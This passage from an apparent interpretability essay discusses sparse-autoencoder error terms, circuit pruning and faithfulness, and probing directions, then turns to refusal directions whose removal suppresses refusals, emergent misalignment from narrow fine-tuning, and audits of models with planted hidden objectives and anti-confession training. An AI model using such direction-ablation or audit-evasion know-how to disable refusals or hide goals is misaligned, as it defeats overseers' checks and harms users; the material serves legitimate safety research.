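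Other SAEs fix the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the others to zero. In one public set for Pythia-70M, each SAE keeps 16 of 32,768 features at each token (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*). If each of our thousand features had its own direction in such an SAE, the 16 it kept would contribute 0.16 to the logit, and the other 9.84 would end up in the error term. If all thousand always occurred together, a single SAE feature could account for the whole effect.

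### What the error term contains

Researchers usually report the size of the error term as a share of the variance in the activations. This share was 1 to 15 percent in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained. Squaring understates weak components here too, so the error term is larger than these percentages indicate.

Suppose an activation has one component of strength 3 and a thousand components of strength 0.04, and the logit is the sum of all the strengths. With the penalty above, the SAE keeps only the strong component. The error term accounts for 15 percent of the activation's squared length (1.6 of 10.6) but 93 percent of the effect on the logit (40 of 43).

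The error term matters in real models. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance on their task fell so far that no circuit could recover it. Removing the error terms from the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less. The experiment doesn't show whether the missing part consisted of many small contributions or of a few large features that the SAEs had failed to learn.

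*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from their inputs. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for an 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235. When the transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or was very confident about.

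The attribution graphs add back what the features miss as error nodes, fixed at their values from the actual run. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scale of the normalisation. Each feature's value before its activation threshold is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. But nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain the refusal.

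### Features that cross the cutoff

Selection also causes a problem when researchers use an attribution graph to predict the effect of an intervention, because a standard graph assumes that the next layer's SAE will still select the same features. When Li set one active feature to zero, the selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five pairs of TopK SAEs.

On one pair, the median error of the standard graph's predictions was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Li then added the predicted changes to the scores of all features, including inactive ones, and selected the top 16 again. This cut the median error to 0.121.

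Yet better predictions of the features gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured how far its preference for the correct verb form shifted. The average error was 0.146 logits with the old selection and 0.285 with the new one, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the 16 highest-scoring features, and the features ranked 16th and 17th have scores of 1.01 and 1.00. If an intervention lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, they swap places. One activation falls from 1.01 to zero and the other rises from zero to 1.02, although the model's own activation vector has barely moved. Recomputing the error term would offset the difference, but Li's test held it at its old value, so the swap looked like a large change in the model. In the public TopK SAEs, the features that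 entered or left the active set typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one.

These jumps depend on the type of SAE. Features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations for the TopK SAEs, but only 5 percent for an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score. In that SAE, an activation grows gradually from zero, so crossing the cutoff changes the activation only slightly.

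Features just below the cutoff also hold much of the information in a graph. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds and translated one SAE's graph into the features of another. The translation recovered 85 percent of the graph, measured by squared size, with all of the second SAE's features, but only 47 percent with just the selected ones. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, compared with 11 percent for a random tenth. However, these percentages measure information in the graph, and Li's output test shows that the graph does not always match the model's behaviour.

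### Pruning the graph

Marks and colleagues prune with an absolute cutoff. They estimate how much the output would change if a feature took its value from a contrasting prompt, and keep the features and error terms whose estimated effect exceeds the cutoff. They prune edges the same way. For the circuit they labelled by hand, the cutoff was 0.1. That cutoff would remove all thousand features in our example, because each contributes 0.01.

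Ameisen and colleagues use a cumulative cutoff, which captures diffuse effects much better. They calculate each node's influence on the output through all paths. If one node supplies 60 percent of the input to a second, and the second supplies 50 percent of the input to the logit, that path gives the first node an influence of 30 percent. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones up to about 80 percent of the total, then keep the edges that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. In the thousand-feature example, this rule would keep 800 features. If one feature contributed 5 and 999 others shared another 5, it would keep the large one and about 600 of the small ones. A large pruned graph would therefore suggest a diffuse effect.

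They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they call them "arbitrary". The table shows how different thresholds change the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Influence kept | Nodes kept | Completeness score | Average influence of each added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.36% |
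| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.12% |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.05% |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones. It is unrelated to the completeness axiom and also differs from circuit completeness.

On this prompt, 27 nodes hold 70 percent of the influence, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound derived earlier limits the effective number of contributors to at most 27 / 0.7² ≈ 55. But the default graph leaves out a fifth of the influence, which is spread over a long tail of nodes, most with an influence of around a thousandth or less. Influence also ignores signs, so it can't show whether the omitted nodes push in the same direction or cancel.

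A graph can include the total contribution of the features it omits. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in image generators. Their graphs can have 10,000 nodes before they merge nodes that represent the same feature at different positions, and they can trace the inputs of only about 1,000 nodes. They add the contributions of untraced features to separate "truncation-error" nodes, which nearly preserves the sum. This is essentially the repair suggested earlier for lists of top scores. Merging positions also preserves the sum, but it can hide contributions that cancel between positions.

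### Labelling what remains

Even after pruning, a graph from *Circuit Tracing* often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand and present a simplified diagram of the most interesting supernodes. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams could reproduce, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Mazur and colleagues studied about 150 pruned graphs of roughly 400 nodes each, but looked at only 50 to 100 nodes in each graph.

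The SAE or transcoder can itself split one concept into many small contributors. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each relevant feature responded to only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Enlarging the transcoder reduces reconstruction error and so recovers contributions from the error term, but it can also divide them more finely.

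Their interventions also suggest that the labelled features are only part of the mechanism. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's prediction, and they had to push it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions miss part of the mechanisms. Contributions from error nodes or unlabelled features could explain why zeroing a feature often wasn't enough, but so could self-repair.

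Labelling features can still be enough for a practical purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer. On balanced data, its output matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent. A person then examined the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent. Most of the influence of gender must therefore have passed through features that a person could recognise. The remaining 4 points above chance could come from features below the cutoff, although retraining the classifier after the removals reduced agreement with gender to 52.0 percent.

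### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Researchers check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring what remains. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, such as the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure circuit completeness, researchers ablate the circuit itself and calculate the same ratio for the rest of the model, which should score 0.

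If the contributions are purely additive, the two scores sum to 1. In the thousand-feature example, a circuit of 100 features has a faithfulness of 0.1, and the other 900 features score 0.9. When the effect is diffuse and is measured on the logit, a small circuit therefore does poorly on both tests.

Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are" after "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Ablating only a few of them eliminated it, even with all the error terms left in place. If the performance had come from many small additive contributions, removing so few nodes would have had almost no effect.

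The hand-labelled circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. If contributions were additive, the rest of the model would supply the other 0.79. But if removing a few nodes eliminates performance here too, the circuit's score and the score of the rest of the model sum to far less than 1. This is probably because the circuit is a chain in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others carry this information to the end of the clause, and others promote the matching verb. Omitting a link from the circuit lowers its faithfulness, and removing one from the model stops the remaining features from working.

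A chain can still include a stage where many features each contribute a little. Suppose one feature detects a plural subject and activates a thousand later features that each add 0.01 to the logit. Removing the first feature removes all 10 units, so the circuit seems to need only that feature when judged by completeness. Measuring faithfulness would reveal the problem, because the first feature alone would score near 0 with the later ones ablated.

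Both tests also miss anything that doesn't vary across the dataset. Ablated parts keep their average values, so a thousand features that are equally active on every sentence still contribute even when the whole model is ablated. As with the choice between two names, anything that raises "is" and "are" equally also cancels out of the difference between them. A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness of 1 and still leave out much of what makes the model predict a verb.

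### The same task in neurons

The case for SAE features rests partly on their giving smaller circuits. Marks and colleagues explained more than half of the performance on agreement with fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most of this gap comes from which values the researchers call neurons and how they score them.

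An MLP block computes its hidden activations, each through its own nonlinear function, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of that output vector. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates.

The nonlinear function makes each hidden activation a distinct unit, but the output coordinates are an arbitrary set of axes in the sense discussed earlier. The stream has 4,096 coordinates in this model, so if one hidden activation raises the logit by 5, each coordinate contributes only 0.0012 on average.

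With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed most of this gap by switching to relevance patching (RelP), which treats each nonlinear step as linear at its current value and divides credit equally between two quantities that the model multiplies together. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP also needs only one backward pass instead of ten. Unlike an SAE circuit, a circuit of neurons has no error term.

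A large number of units doesn't prove that the effect is diffuse, because the researchers may have chosen poor units or used a noisy scoring method. A small number is harder to explain this way, because the 200 neurons passed tests that ablate the other parts and measure the result in the original model. A choice of units can't easily create a small circuit that passes these tests.

### Whether a circuit recurs across examples

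A circuit for a task is an average over examples, and different examples may use different parts. Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They kept the top 10 percent of parts for each example, then measured how much of each circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the circuits for that task.

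| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

These are medians across models and tasks. Whole components recur in most examples, but single neurons rarely recur. SAE features, tested only in Gemma-2-2B, were slightly more consistent than neurons.

A diffuse effect would produce this kind of instability. If thousands of neurons have nearly equal scores, small differences between inputs determine which of them reach the top tenth. But the examples may also depend on different neurons, as they do in arithmetic, where a heuristic applies only to certain problems. Either way, the few shared neurons are important. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing equally many random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the models' original accuracy.

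The stability of whole components also does not show that a task has a small, fixed mechanism. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can appear in every circuit even if different neurons matter each time. With integrated gradients, removing another task's component circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits.

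The choice of scoring method had an even larger effect. For components, the scores from integrated gradients and RelP had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 percent of the components found in either one, whereas circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent when Li and Subramani used integrated gradients for both. At most one of two lists this different can be the right short explanation, though some disagreement is harmless, since two accurate methods with a little noise would rank nearly equal contributions differently.

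### Are the circuits small, or do the tests favour small ones?

The best evidence for small circuits again comes from subject–verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a pathway in Pythia-1b with 18 neurons and one attention head. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced this preference by 78 percent. Swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83 percent of the way to that sentence's value. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73 and 82 percent.

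Yao and colleagues also ablated the attention head together with every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. The preference fell by 83 percent, only 5 percentage points more than when they ablated the circuit alone. If many small contributions from the other neurons had added up to a large effect in the same direction, ablating them together should have revealed it.

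The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when the circuit involved many more neurons than it did later. The circuit then shrank unevenly while accuracy stayed high. At the subject, half of the effect required 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how widely a model spreads a computation. These counts also cover only half of the effect, so many more neurons could each contribute a little to the rest.

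Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, dropped three whose removal made little difference, and describe the result as one pathway rather than the complete mechanism. A second head and neurons at other positions also carry information about number.

Circuits can be much smaller in models trained to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

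Another circuit from Gao and colleagues counts nested brackets using a diffuse sum. An attention head averages a "bracket detector" over all the tokens so far, so each bracket contributes less as the text gets longer. From this, they correctly predicted that long lists would make the model fail. Long lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. In this case, one short rule describes many small contributions well enough to predict behaviour on new inputs.

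The sixteenfold difference suggests that standard training spreads the same behaviour over many more connections, so these results don't show that ordinary models have equally small circuits. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

Circuit-finding methods also favour small circuits, because researchers often judge a method by how small a circuit it finds at a given level of performance. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* optimises for few edges and reports circuits with less than half as many edges as those found by earlier methods. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons and finds that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant to the task. These results show that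 earlier circuits contained parts that weren't needed for the task. But a part that isn't needed to pass the test can still contribute to the output in an ordinary run.

Lenient criteria for success also favour small circuits. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct answer. In the thousand-feature example, such a search would drop 317 features, even though each contributes exactly as much as any of the 683 it keeps.

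For agreement, the first reading is better supported. Different groups have found small circuits in several models, and these circuits pass tests they would fail if the choice of verb depended heavily on diffuse effects. But agreement is an unusually easy case, because the model only has to carry one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. The 20 Python tasks are likewise choices between two completions. By contrast, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* found that reproducing the model's whole prediction on ordinary text required much larger subgraphs.

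## Scoring groups and directions instead of single features

A thousand scores of 0.01 are hard to interpret even when they are all correct. Scoring larger units might help, but a more accurate method won't. Researchers can score a whole group of features, or a direction, which is a vector in activation space that combines many neurons into one weighted sum.

### Products need groups, but sums do not

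*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores for single features cannot describe some simple functions accurately. For every set of features that could be deleted from an input, the paper compares the true change in output with the change that the scores predict. The total deletion error is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and both features equal 1. Deleting x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 1. If each feature has a score of 1, the scores predict both single deletions correctly but add up to a predicted drop of 2 for the joint deletion. If each has a score of 0.5, the joint prediction is correct but each single prediction is off by 0.5. The total absolute error is 1 in both cases, and no other pair of scores does better. A single group score of 1, counted once whenever either or both features are deleted, predicts all three drops correctly.

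For longer products, You et al. use linear programming to derive a lower bound on the total error over all possible deletions. From results for 2 to 20 features, they conjecture that this bound grows exponentially. The number of possible deletions also doubles with each added feature, so the error per deletion need not grow. The smallest possible total is 1 over 3 deletions (0.33 per deletion) for a product of two features, and 184,755 over about a million deletions (0.18 per deletion) for a product of 20. They prove a similar bound for inserting features into an empty input when the function is a sum of two overlapping products. Scoring suitable groups of features reduces both the deletion and insertion errors to zero for any polynomial, and requires at most one group for each set of features that the polynomial multiplies together.

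These bounds concern products. In a plain sum, single-feature scores predict every deletion exactly, and the theorem on groups doesn't reduce the number of scores. In the thousand-feature example, it allows a thousand groups of one feature each. Larger groups would make the predictions worse. A group of 20 would score 0.2, so the predicted drop from deleting one member would be 0.2, when the logit actually falls by 0.01. The only reason to group features in a diffuse sum is that people can read fifty scores more easily than a thousand.

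### Learning the groups

You and colleagues also built a method, likewise called Sum-of-Parts, that converts an existing model into one that predicts from groups. An attention module selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20 percent of an image's patches or a text's tokens. The original model makes a separate prediction from each group, with the rest of the input masked. A second module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final prediction is the weighted average of the group predictions. Both modules learn from the correct labels alone, without examples of good groups.

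The table compares error rates on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. For SHAP, LIME and RISE (which scores features by masking the input at random), the researchers kept the top-scoring 20 percent of features as a single group.

| Method | ImageNet-S | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, whole input | 9.7% | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% |
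| SHAP, top 20 percent | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| LIME, top 20 percent | 32.7% | 47.5% |
| RISE, top 20 percent | 73.2% | 36.6% |

Learned groups did best on images and tied for best on text. The lead over SHAP on images seems to depend on having several groups, since cutting the number from five to two raised the error by 6 percentage points. You et al. also checked that the shapes of the groups did not reveal the label. A separate network given only which patches were in each group predicted the label no better than chance.

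The method would fail on the thousand-feature example. Any group of 200 features gives a logit of −5 + 2 = −3, so every weighted average is also −3, while the original model's logit is +5. In the concentrated case, a group that includes the large feature gives about +4.2. Some of the increase in error on ImageNet-S, from 9.7 to 26.7 percent, could therefore come from photographs where the evidence is spread over more than a fifth of the patches. However, heavily masked images also differ from the images the original model was trained on, which could contribute to the increase.

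### Groups chosen in advance

Adding up existing scores avoids this problem because the model still receives the whole input. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) did this for networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from the activity of thousands of genes. They grouped the genes using KEGG, a database of biological pathways. They then summed the scores of the genes in each pathway and rescaled the sums to correct for genes that belong to several. A residual term holds the scores of genes that belong to none, so the group scores still add up to the change in output. Several high-scoring pathways matched earlier findings about the two diseases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers looked for the matches after seeing the scores.

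Grouping makes the list more informative only if the features in each group respond to the same thing. In the thousand-feature example, fifty random groups of 20 would score 0.2 each, so the scores would be as uniform as in the original list. If 900 of the features respond to the make of scanner and 100 respond to the tissue, grouping them that way gives scores of 9 and 1. A doctor can then see that the classifier relies mostly on the scanner when it should rely on the tissue. The individual scores are the same in both groupings, but the second requires someone to know or find out what each feature responds to.

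### Adding up weak signals along a direction

Researchers can find a direction without knowing what each neuron does. The simplest method takes the mean activations on inputs that have some property and subtracts the mean activations on inputs that lack it. The difference is a vector with one entry per neuron. A linear probe is similar, but its weights come from training a classifier to predict the property from the activations.

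Suppose the property shifts each of 1,000 neurons by 0.1 standard deviations. With one neuron, the best cutoff classifies 52 percent of inputs correctly, barely better than a coin toss. The mean-difference vector has 0.1 in every entry, and scaling it to length 1 makes each entry 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. Projecting an input onto this direction multiplies each activation by 0.032 and adds the results, so the property shifts the projection by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.032 ≈ 3.2. If the neurons' noise is independent, the projection has a standard deviation of 1, and the best cutoff classifies 94 percent of inputs correctly.

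Correlated noise can remove most of this gain, as it does for pooled statistical tests. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of just 0.01, the projection's standard deviation rises to 3.3 and the shift is less than one standard deviation. Adding more neurons cannot raise it above one. However, correlation reduces the gain only when the shared noise lies along the direction. If the property raises half the neurons and lowers the other half, while the noise tends to move them all together, the shared noise cancels and the shift stays at about 3.2 standard deviations.

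Both methods also need labelled examples, so someone has to know what to label. With 128 examples of each kind, the error in each neuron's estimated shift is about 0.125, larger than the true shift of 0.1. The estimated direction is therefore partly wrong, and the shift along it is only 2.0 standard deviations even when the noise is independent. This is still far better than any single neuron.

Directions can remove a diffuse effect as well as detect it. Suppose the model in our example has 2,000 scanner features, each contributing at most 0.01 to the logit. Each scan from one make of scanner activates a random 1,000 of them, while other scans activate none, so the mean difference is 0.5 for every feature. Removing the component along this direction from a scan's activations subtracts 0.5 from all 2,000 features. The active ones fall from 1 to 0.5 and the inactive ones from 0 to −0.5, so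 their contributions cancel. This single intervention removes the whole effect, and the logit drops from +5 to −5.

The labels connect the direction to the scanner. Without them, a researcher could still remove the direction of the logit's own weights, but this would show only that the logit depends on whatever raises it.

### Refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends on a single direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, although such models decline harmful requests on many topics and in many wordings. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at several layers and positions, then selected the direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Removing that direction throughout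 the model greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

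Removal was more selective than addition. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly. The original result therefore seems sound for harmful requests, but the behaviour a direction captures depends on the examples used to compute it. *Minionese* (2026) describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when it complies.

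### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or poor medical advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated topics. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction between the activations for misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that removing this direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing it at one layer cut the rate to 4 percent. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90 and 78 percent of their misalignment.

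*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare average feature activations in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then took the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most and tested each one by adding its direction to the model's activations. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

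The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features whose activity had fallen. Restoring one of them, associated with the model's usual assistant manner, brought misalignment below 1 percent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model, so they seem to protect against it.

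*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B induced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. This shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not that it accounts for the behaviour after fine-tuning. In two of the models, the features that best induced misalignment did not consistently suppress it in fine-tuned versions. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning also did not predict how strongly adding it would affect behaviour, so ranking features by that change would have been a poor way to find the important ones.

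Nadaf's own experiments suggest that it also matters when a subspace is removed. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from the differences in activations. Removing a subspace of this kind throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Removing it only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment.

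The rest might depend on other directions, or removal at that stage might be less effective. The result during fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the model no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour either. Nadaf cannot tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Together, the studies suggest that a few directions strongly influence emergent misalignment, and that each direction's share of the effect varies with how researchers found it.

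### From a direction back to its causes

A direction shows that a model represents something, but not which inputs or components produced it. To find these, researchers can treat the projection onto the direction as an output and attribute that. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they built a direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses. They then copied the outputs of 368 attention heads, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved towards the direction.

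Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the contributions of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and measured how often the modified model gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
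| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads were in the same layers as the selected ones. These rates are based on only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The direction may also reflect the content or style of the responses, which all came from the medical model.

Five heads also leave much of the direction unexplained. Copying all five into the original model moved its activations 22 percent of the way to the fine-tuned model's value for medical advice, 48 percent for financial advice and 52 percent for sports. The rest could come from a few more large contributors, such as MLP blocks, or from many small ones. Tracing the scanner direction back to an image would raise the same difficulty. If the scanner leaves a faint pattern over the whole scan, the projection is itself a sum of tiny contributions from thousands of pixels. The direction captures what those pixels have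 in common, but a saliency map of the projection would be as flat as a saliency map of the logit.

A direction may also involve more neurons than the behaviour requires. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to make models perform 12 tasks, such as translating a word into French, without instructions or examples in the prompt. Adding a standard steering vector, which changes every coordinate of the residual stream, gave average accuracies of 33 to 63 percent in two models, even at the best layer for each task. Adjusting 64 neurons spread across layers gave 87 to 98 percent in the same models.

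The 64 neurons came from a search that adjusted them jointly. When Ernst and colleagues instead chose the 64 neurons with the largest individually estimated effects and scaled them all by the same factor, average accuracy was only 53 to 74 percent across three models. In the French task, some of the 16 highest-ranked neurons lowered the logit of the correct answer, and the effect of changing one neuron depended on how much another had changed. A small group of neurons can therefore have a large effect even when individual scores are a poor guide to which neurons belong in it. Adjusting these neurons in the right way was enough to make the model perform a task, but that doesn't show that the model relies on so few in an ordinary run.

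## Whether an interpretability audit would notice a diffuse influence

The researchers who traced refusal and emergent misalignment to a few directions knew what behaviour they were looking for. An interpretability auditor, who uses a model's internals to find out whether it has an undisclosed behaviour or goal, also has to work out what to look for.

### What auditors read inside a model

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes audits that use a sparse autoencoder. The tool runs 50 generic prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer. At each token, it keeps the top 50 autoencoder features. A language model then judges whether the features at each token share a theme, and the tool discards the tokens where they don't. An investigator agent, itself a language model, reads the descriptions of the remaining features and questions the audited model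 in an ordinary chat. Finally, the agent writes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right.

In the thousand-feature example, the 50 features on the list carry only 5 percent of the effect, but they may still be enough for the agent to guess correctly. If all thousand features respond to the make of scanner, so do those 50, and the agent can identify what they have in common.

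The sample misses the scanner features if too many other features rank above them. Suppose the tool ranks features by activation, each scanner feature has an activation of 1, and 60 features for the anatomy in the scan have activations of 5. The anatomy features then fill all 50 places. The theme filter can also miss the influence, because if the thousand features have nothing obvious in common, it treats them as noise and discards the token.

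Other tools have similar cutoffs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested an autoencoder tool that returns the top 15 features at each token. It also tested two tools that don't rank features. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders write a description of an activation. Both take in the whole activation, including its small components, but a short description has to leave most of it out.

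Developers report some of their audits in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and gradient attributions to find the causally important features. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale, on which 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the internal state has no connection to anything the model does, and 6 or more means it connects to a concrete choice. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6, which was 43 percent for this question.

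That share also depends on a cutoff. If awareness of being tested slightly influenced every transcript and each scored 4, the reported figure would be 0 percent. The average score would reveal such a pattern, but it couldn't distinguish awareness that slightly influences behaviour from awareness that has no influence. cheema complains that the card includes little about how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

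Karvonen and colleagues point out that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on questions without ground truth, so nobody can check the readings against a known answer. They also note that most of the cards' examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test audits by training a behaviour into a model and checking whether auditors who don't know about it can discover it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) found a hidden objective trained into a model this way. A human team can take each test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

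*AuditBench* replaces them with the investigator agent. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

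| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

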